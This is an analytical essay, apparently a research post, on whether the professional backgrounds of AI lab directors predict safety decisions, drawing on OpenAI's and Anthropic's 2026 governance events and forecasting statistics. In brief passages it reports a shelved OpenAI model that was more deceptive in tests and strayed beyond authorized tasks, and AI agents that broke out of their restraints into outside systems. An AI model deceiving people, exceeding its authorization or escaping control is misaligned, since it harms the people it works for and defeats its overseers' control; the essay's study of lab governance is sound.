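Altman returned within a week of his dismissal. More than 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI that year. McCauley testified that the board heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the dismissal was "amateur city" and that he never got a clear account of Altman's alleged lack of candor, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

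Neither the employees nor Microsoft had any legal power to remove a director, but the directors gave way because they would have controlled very little if all the staff had left. As at Ben & Jerry's, the outcome was the opposite of what the board had voted for.

Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and within days signed the letter asking for his return. When he testified in 2026, he stood by his part in the dismissal but said of OpenAI that he "didn't want it to be destroyed". He also made the commercial argument: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." His professional background was the same when he voted and when he signed the letter, but the likely consequences of the dismissal had become more serious.

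Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and people from business and government took most of the new seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, testified that she worried the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience". By the end of 2024 she had learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team. OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control.

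This fits the simple prediction, but there are other possible explanations. Campbell saw OpenAI move from research towards commercial products during her years there, so the trend may have begun under the old board. Management usually decides which teams to keep, and Altman had more power after he returned than before he left. Any later board also knew that the staff had once overruled the directors, which would make even a director with 20 years in AI safety hesitate.

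### The restructuring and the attorneys general

OpenAI's next large conflict was over who would control the business. In December 2024, its board proposed turning the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The board probably changed its mind because of pressure from the attorneys general, who can enforce a charity's purpose. It had almost the same members in both months, so their careers can't explain the change.

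Both attorneys general allowed the restructuring that October, with conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out her conditions in a statement of no objection. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee keeps the power to halt a release, and OpenAI must notify Jennings's office before making major changes to its governance.

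The first of these conditions is stricter than the balancing that Delaware's benefit-corporation statute requires, so directors' careers should matter less under it. But someone still has to decide which questions are about safety. If managers present an early launch to the board as a sales decision, the directors may keep balancing mission against profit, and a former banker and a former safety researcher could disagree about whether the stricter condition applies.

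Musk's lawyers also made a different argument against the restructuring. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and again in 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. An OpenAI lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more. He was testifying for Musk at $1,500 an hour and assumed that the facts Musk's lawyers gave him were true.

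Even if Schizer is right, the failure he describes is a charity's bad bargain with its investors. A board could sell the nonprofit's stake too cheaply and still be very careful about releasing models, or the reverse, so the restructuring gives little evidence about how the directors would trade safety against speed. On paper it benefited both sides, since investors got ordinary shares and the Foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board.

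Musk wanted about $150 billion in damages for the nonprofit, an order returning OpenAI to nonprofit status, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to the German broadcaster DW. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, finding "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's view (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The directors' testimony is still useful because they gave it under oath, but no court has decided whose account of 2023 is right.

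### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the conflict that worries safety advocates, in which a company must choose whether to sell a finished model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive in tests and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

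The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee used that power here. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, publicly explained the decision, which suggests that staff stopped the model and the committee at most confirmed their choice. Managers may also have expected the committee to refuse the release, in which case its members influenced the result without voting.

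OpenAI had added two bankers to its boards on July 21 and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and its safety committee on September 9. If bankers make a board less cautious and safety researchers make it more cautious, these appointments gave reason to forecast either a release or a delay.

A simple calculation shows how little we can learn from the result. Suppose the old board had a 50% chance of shelving such a model. If bankers matter, their arrival lowers that chance by 15 percentage points, and if Christiano matters, his arrival raises it by 15. An analyst who considers all four combinations equally likely then learns that OpenAI shelved the model. The analyst's probability that bankers matter should fall only from 50% to 42.5%, and the probability that Christiano matters should rise only from 50% to 57.5%.

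| Which newcomers matter | Chance of shelving | Belief before | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Only the bankers | 35% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Only Christiano | 65% | 25% | 32.5% |
| Both | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The analyst's belief that Christiano matters rises from 50% to 57.5%, and that the bankers matter falls from 50% to 42.5%. The analyst still could not rule out any of the four combinations, because "both" and "neither" predict the same thing.

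OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a week before Christiano joined and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 19 days after he joined, but this timing is weaker evidence of his influence than it looks. The models were different, and the second apparently did worse in its tests. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny that month, after its AI agents had broken out of their restraints and entered outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took these risks, so they may not have needed persuading. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a sensible warning against reading too much into his appointment.

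The two bankers may not have objected to shelving the model. One of them, Robin Vince, was once a chief risk officer. OpenAI was thought to be preparing for a stock market listing, and a model that deceives its users is hard to sell to large companies. The commercial loss was probably modest, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If holding the model back served both the mission and the business, directors of every background had reason to support it.

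### Anthropic slows down

Anthropic went further in one respect by delaying a model it had not yet trained. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay ran from November to January, and Amodei said its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted it.

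Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). New stockholders usually don't want product releases delayed, but Anthropic announced the pause 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

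In the passage on the delay, Amodei writes that "we" decided, without naming the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors may have voted on the delay, discussed it informally or learned of it afterwards. Outsiders cannot tell which, or whether the trustees had any part in the decision.

Anthropic slowed down, even though its directors come mainly from business. An analyst who relied on their professional backgrounds would have wrongly predicted that the board would favor speed.

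The founders' power may explain why. If the three directors elected by the Trust had opposed the delay, and the two Amodeis and the investor Yasmin Razavi had supported it, the vote would have been tied, and Dario Amodei could have broken the tie under the charter in force in early October. The Trust's directors would have needed Razavi's vote to defeat him, and the founders now decide whether she keeps her seat. The decision therefore shows what the founders wanted, but almost nothing about what the Trust's directors would do if they had a majority of their own, or if the founders wanted to go faster.

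Amodei's public statements were a better guide than anyone's résumé. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". But between the two essays, Anthropic filed a prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, it told investors that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. A forecaster would have had to guess which statement to believe. The essay was the better guide this time, though earlier safety pledges by AI companies have often failed.

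It is also unclear how far the delay set safety against profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented staff and competitors then copy those practices. He reports similar effects on customers. If he is right, a company recovers some of what it loses from a delay through better recruits and a better reputation, and a director from business could support the delay for those reasons alone. He also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times the company has not done the right thing, and that circumstances sometimes forced its decisions.

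### How much the delay was worth

Eli Lifland and other forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic did not stop its research, so staff can keep finding better methods during the delay and use them when training begins, recovering most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

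Anthropic made a less prominent commitment that may matter more. It said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its AI's capabilities. The forecasters expect that doing this throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic described the waiting period as an experiment that it might not continue.

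The figure of two or three days measures how much safer the delay makes the world. Someone studying the board also needs to know how much money the company was willing to lose. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised sales by a tenth, and the delay pushes its release back by the full six weeks, Anthropic gives up roughly $0.8 billion. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since the delay may be expensive and still achieve little by itself. In that case, it is better evidence of the founders' intentions than of safety.

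### What outside reviewers found

Almost six weeks before the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

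The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Anthropic let this criticism appear a month before its listing, which is mild evidence of good faith.

The criticism also gives a reason for the delay. If a company is safe mainly because its models are weak, each stronger model makes it less safe, so it should improve alignment before training the next one. A second assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on November 5. With much greater access to the company's data, the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But they found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI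 that speeds up AI research.

Amodei did not say that either review influenced him, but the reviews draw attention to an earlier, less obvious decision. In the summer Anthropic judged its models acceptable and carried on, and in November it decided that its standards were too low for its next model. No director joined or left between May and the last reports before the listing. If the board was still the same in November, its make-up can't explain why the company's behavior changed. The Trust gained two members in that time, an economist and a physicist, but nobody has linked either to the delay.

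### Restraint under two different boards

OpenAI shelved its model nine weeks before Anthropic announced its delay. Different bodies choose the two companies' directors, and only OpenAI had machine-learning researchers on its safety committee. Because the companies acted similarly within weeks of each other under such different boards, a shared cause is a more natural explanation than the directors' careers.

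Both companies had many of the same reasons for restraint. AI agents had broken into outside systems, an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest at what he saw as irresponsible development, and watchdogs were pressing the industry to slow down. Both companies also depend on business customers who dislike unpredictable software. Directors' careers may still have influenced how the companies showed restraint. For instance, a background in the drug industry may have made one Anthropic director comfortable with delaying a product until the evidence improved. The public record contains too little information to test this.

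These cases are also a skewed sample, because companies have good reason to publicize holding back a model for safety and to conceal overriding a safety concern. Musk's lawyers alleged at trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer testified that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model later proved safe. The jury did not have to decide whether the allegation was true, so a researcher could not reliably count it as a case of putting commerce ahead of safety.

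## Turning board composition into an indicator

To test whether a lab's board predicts its choices, an analyst has to turn the board's composition into a number and score the choices. Both steps involve judgment, and an analyst who makes those judgments after seeing what the labs did can get almost any answer.

### Coding one board twice

Recording each director's longest career is as reasonable as recording their last full-time job. The longest career is probably a better guide to habits of judgment, and the last job to current contacts and reputation. The table covers the six people on Anthropic's board at its listing, with the longest career coded by type of work and the last job by employer.

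| Director | Last full-time job | Longest career |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Commercial (Anthropic) | Not commercial (AI research) |
| Daniela Amodei | Commercial (Anthropic) | Commercial (technology management) |
| Yasmin Razavi | Commercial (venture capital) | Commercial (venture capital) |
| Reed Hastings | Commercial (Netflix) | Commercial (Netflix) |
| Chris Liddell | Not commercial (White House) | Commercial (corporate finance) |
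| Vas Narasimhan | Commercial (Novartis) | Commercial (drug industry) |
| **Commercial share** | **83%** | **83%** |

The two rules produce the same share but classify two of the six directors differently. Two coders who each picked five directors at random to label commercial would match on about 4.3 of the six on average, so the rules match slightly less often than expected by chance.

The analyst has good reason to leave out the Amodeis, since their last job is running the company whose behavior the analyst wants to predict. The share of commercial directors then depends on whether they are classified by last job or longest career. Of the four outside directors, three (75%) are commercial by last job and all four are by longest career.

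Narasimhan is hard to classify. Palazzolo's organization chart for The Information, *Anthropic*, lists him only as the chief executive of Novartis. Anthropic itself introduced him as a "physician-scientist" who had worked on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis programs early in his career and had overseen the development of more than 35 medicines. If a coder counts developing medicines as medical work, the share of the whole board whose longest career was commercial falls to 67%. If the coder counts Narasimhan as commercial, and Dario Amodei too because he did much of his research at companies, the share rises to 100%.

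At OpenAI, the hardest director to classify is Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician whose last full-time job was running the Gates Foundation but who spent longer in the drug industry. Coding her by longest career instead of last job is enough to raise the commercial share of the OpenAI Foundation's board from 64% to 73%, and that of the company's board from 78% to 89%.

Counting the years a director spent in each sector would make these jumps smaller. A director with 15 years in industry and 10 in charities would count as 0.6 of a commercial director. Coders should take the years from dated job histories, because companies write their directors' biographies to suit the appointment. Anthropic described Liddell's career as one spent "at the intersection of technology, public service, and governance", which would support either code.

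The analyst also has to choose the date on which to count the board's members. Palazzolo's chart, last updated on May 18, 2026, includes Jay Kreps, who resigned that month. Two people coding the board in May could have counted different directors.

### Choosing the outcome and the time lag

Whether a lab kept or dropped a commitment is the easiest outcome to score, because anyone can compare two dated versions of a text. But the score can be correlated with board composition only if it varies between labs, and all four labs that the Future of Life Institute criticized for weakening their pause pledges would get the same score.

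The text should come from a legal filing where possible. According to the institute, xAI stopped being a benefit corporation in May 2024 but was still claiming to be one in court a year later. An analyst who relied on xAI's statements would have scored the commitment as kept.

Delayed releases reflect the conflict between safety and sales more directly, but outsiders rarely know the planned date. One workable rule is to count a release as delayed if it comes at least 30 days after a date that the company announced or that two news organizations reported. The rule should apply whatever reason the company gives, since every lab would rather blame safety than a bug. As a result, some of the delays counted will have nothing to do with safety.

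A lab's safety budget, in money or computing power, would measure the trade-off most directly. But labs don't publish comparable figures, and a lab could raise its figure by relabeling existing work on product reliability as safety work.

The time lag matters as much as the outcome. An analyst might record each board's composition on January 1 and count outcomes from July 1 to the following June 30. The six-month gap gives new directors time to learn the business and excludes most decisions managers made before those directors arrived. Under this rule, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would not count for or against OpenAI's 2026 appointees, who had all joined in the ten weeks before it.

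An analyst who chooses among two coding rules, three outcomes and four time lags after seeing the results has 24 possible tests. If directors' careers have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Tests on the same labs would overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but still far above 5%.

### How little six labs can show

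The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies. Three of them, Google DeepMind, Alibaba Cloud and xAI, belong to larger companies whose directors mostly oversee other businesses. One of the other six is Meta, whose directors also oversee several social networks.

With six labs, the correlation between board composition and an outcome must exceed about 0.81 to reach the usual 5% significance level, and with all nine companies it must exceed 0.67. Correlations that strong would be surprising, because most of the studies of lenders, banks and social enterprises found only small links.

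If the true correlation is 0.3, a researcher would need about 85 boards for an 80% chance of detecting it. With six labs, the chance is about 8%, and any significant result would be a correlation of at least 0.81, nearly three times the true value.

Following the same labs for longer helps less than it seems to, because boards and policies change slowly. Six labs over ten years give 60 annual records, but if the correlation between a lab's records from different years is 0.8, those 60 contain about as much information as seven independent records.

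### Reasoning from decisions to boards, and from boards to decisions

An observer also learns little about a board's makeup from one decision. In the earlier voting example, a board with a commercial majority took the profitable option about 75% of the time, and one with a mission majority about 47%. If the observer initially considers the two kinds of board equally likely, the probability of a commercial majority rises to 0.747 / (0.747 + 0.466), or about 62%, after a profitable choice and falls to about 32% after the opposite choice. If the board does have a commercial majority, the observer would typically need about 18 decisions to become 95% sure of it.

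We can know who sits on a lab's board, but directors' priorities are hidden. Anyone who tries to infer them from the lab's decision to shelve one model has to do the same calculation.

A forecaster works in the other direction, predicting the choice from the board. Without knowing which of the two boards is deciding, the forecaster would put the chance of the profitable option at 61%, and would be right 61% of the time by always predicting it. Knowing the board changes the forecast to 75% or 47%, and the forecaster's best guess is then right 64% of the time.

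A finer measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Knowing the board's composition improves the score from 0.239 to 0.219, or about 8%. In the version of the example where the chief executive decides most conflicts, the improvement is about 0.5%.

These figures also depend on the forecaster comparing boards with different majorities. Both of OpenAI's boards and Anthropic's board have commercial majorities under both coding rules, so forecasts based on composition would be similar for the two companies.

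### Appointments for show

Investors have already tried scoring boards on a large scale. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested four commercial ratings of how well companies were governed. The best known, from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), rated more than 9,000 companies on 64 variables, including board composition and independence. The rating had almost no ability to predict later accounting corrections, lawsuits or financial performance. The other three did slightly better, and the four barely correlated with one another.

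ISS said it had run more than 4,000 statistical tests linking governance to risk and performance. At the 5% level, about 200 would look significant by chance. Daines and colleagues add that most earlier research on governance ratings had compared them with past or current results, which can't show whether the ratings predict anything.

Companies took the ratings seriously anyway. Directors in a 2007 survey ranked ISS third among the groups that most influenced their boards, and Daines and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that managers changed their practices to get better scores. The ratings concerned shareholders' interests rather than a public mission, but an AI lab would have the same reason to improve its score if regulators or customers began to track its directors' professional backgrounds.

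Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board shows how easily a score can move. It lowered the share of directors whose last job was commercial from 70% to 64%. The share on the company's board stayed at 78%, because the Foundation made him only a non-voting observer there. An analyst who tracked the Foundation's board would have recorded a shift towards the mission, even though the company's board still had the same voting members.

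But Christiano also got a vote on the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Giving a safety researcher that power is much riskier for a lab that intends to ignore safety than for one that means to be careful, since the researcher might use it, or resign and explain why. Economists call such an action a costly signal, and it is informative only if it is harder for insincere actors to take than for sincere ones.

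For example, suppose half of all labs are sincere about safety and 80% of those would appoint a safety researcher to the board. If the seat carries no power, 60% of the insincere labs might do the same for the publicity, and the appointment would raise the probability that a lab is sincere only from 50% to 57%. If the seat comes with a veto and only 20% of insincere labs would risk appointing a safety researcher, the probability rises to 80%.

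Christiano can't block a release alone, because the committee's other members can outvote him. His seat deserves more weight than a place on an advisory panel, but less than a personal veto.

### Measures that might work better

An analyst could skip careers and record what the overseers are able to do. The table compares five such measures.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
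| Who can replace directors | The Foundation, for the company's whole board | The Trust for a majority of seats, the founders for the rest | Rarely changes, so it gives few warnings |
| Power to veto a release | The Safety and Security Committee | None known for the Trust | Its use is usually secret |
| Access to information | Two Foundation directors observe the company's board | The Trust gets advance notice of some actions | Outsiders can't see what managers leave out |
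| Overseers' equity | The Foundation held 26% in October 2025 | Trustees hold none | People without equity may still defer to management |
| Recorded dissent | None on the 2025 restructuring | None published | Directors often settle disputes before voting |

Replacement power is the hardest of these to fake because it is written into legal documents. It also predicted events at Ben & Jerry's better than directors' careers did. But it is more useful for comparing labs than for detecting change within one. A leading indicator must change before the outcome does, and a charter may stay the same for years while the people who control the votes change their minds.

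loops found that under Anthropic's charter as of early October 2026, the Trust had to receive notice before the company transferred a sufficiently capable model or most of its shares changed hands. The trustees could then try to stop the deal through the directors they had chosen. The right to notice covers these rare events but not the weekly safety results that a trustee would need to judge a launch.

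Recorded dissent would be the most direct evidence, but there is little of it. OpenAI reports that its board approved the terms of the 2025 restructuring unanimously. A unanimous vote could mean that nobody objected, or that the objectors had already won changes or given up.

Resignations may soon be more informative at Anthropic, because a listed American company must disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. That rule did not yet apply to Anthropic when Kreps left, and it still doesn't apply to OpenAI.

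Legislators could also change which features of a board are worth measuring. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have an AI safety committee on the board. If every lab had one, analysts could no longer use its existence to distinguish careful labs from careless ones, and would have to compare the committees' powers and members.

### What existing scorecards rate

One of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers company structure and mandate. The index gives reviewers evidence on legal form, ownership and directors' duties, but its criteria don't include directors' careers. The July 2026 entry on Anthropic repeats the summer 2025 text, so it omits that directors chosen by the Trust became a majority in April, although the institute collected evidence until June 3.

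In the index, Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability and OpenAI a C. Those grades also reflect how each company treats whistleblowers, and the reviewers chose their own weights, so nobody can work out how much the boards affected the grades. The index's overall grades would also be a poor outcome measure for a study of boards, because they already take company structure into account.

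A more detailed scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), comes closer by scoring whether the board has a committee that oversees all decisions involving risk. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI zero. On a separate criterion for oversight bodies outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% and OpenAI zero. The committee criterion makes up only 2.5% of a company's total rating, and who sits on the committee doesn't affect the score.

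Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the creator of another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, admits to not feeling "great about the numbers" and treats them mostly as a way to organize information. It would be sensible to add directors' careers to a scorecard in the same way. Readers could look them up, but the careers would not affect the grade until someone had shown that using them improves forecasts.

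### A test with registered forecasts

To show that, researchers would have to publish their method and forecasts before the outcomes were known. A test starting in 2027 could run as follows:

1. Two coders independently record the career of every director serving on January 1, under both rules. They publish their codes and any disagreements by the end of the month.
2. The researchers publish a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given organization will loosen a written commitment between July 2027 and June 2028. They name the document that will settle each question.
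3. They register two sets of forecasts. The first uses each organization's past conduct, finances, public statements and rules for replacing directors. The second uses all of that plus the directors' careers.
4. An outsider scores both sets in July 2028. The researchers commit in advance to dropping the indicator if the second set isn't better by a stated margin.

The first set of forecasts has to be good, or the test will overstate how well the indicator predicts. A baseline that ignored executives' statements, such as Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down, would be too easy to beat.

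The main obstacle is that there are too few questions. If careers were as informative as in the voting example and every question were independent, the researchers would need about 350 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the second set of forecasts was better. Six labs with two clear conflicts each per year would take about 29 years to produce that many.

Researchers could get 350 answers in a single year by asking one question per organization about nonprofit hospitals or microfinance lenders. They could register forecasts for the AI labs at the same time but score them separately, since a good result for hospitals might not carry over to AI labs. They would also have to state beforehand whether they expect an AI lab to resemble a nonprofit or a for-profit hospital, because the California results differed between the two.
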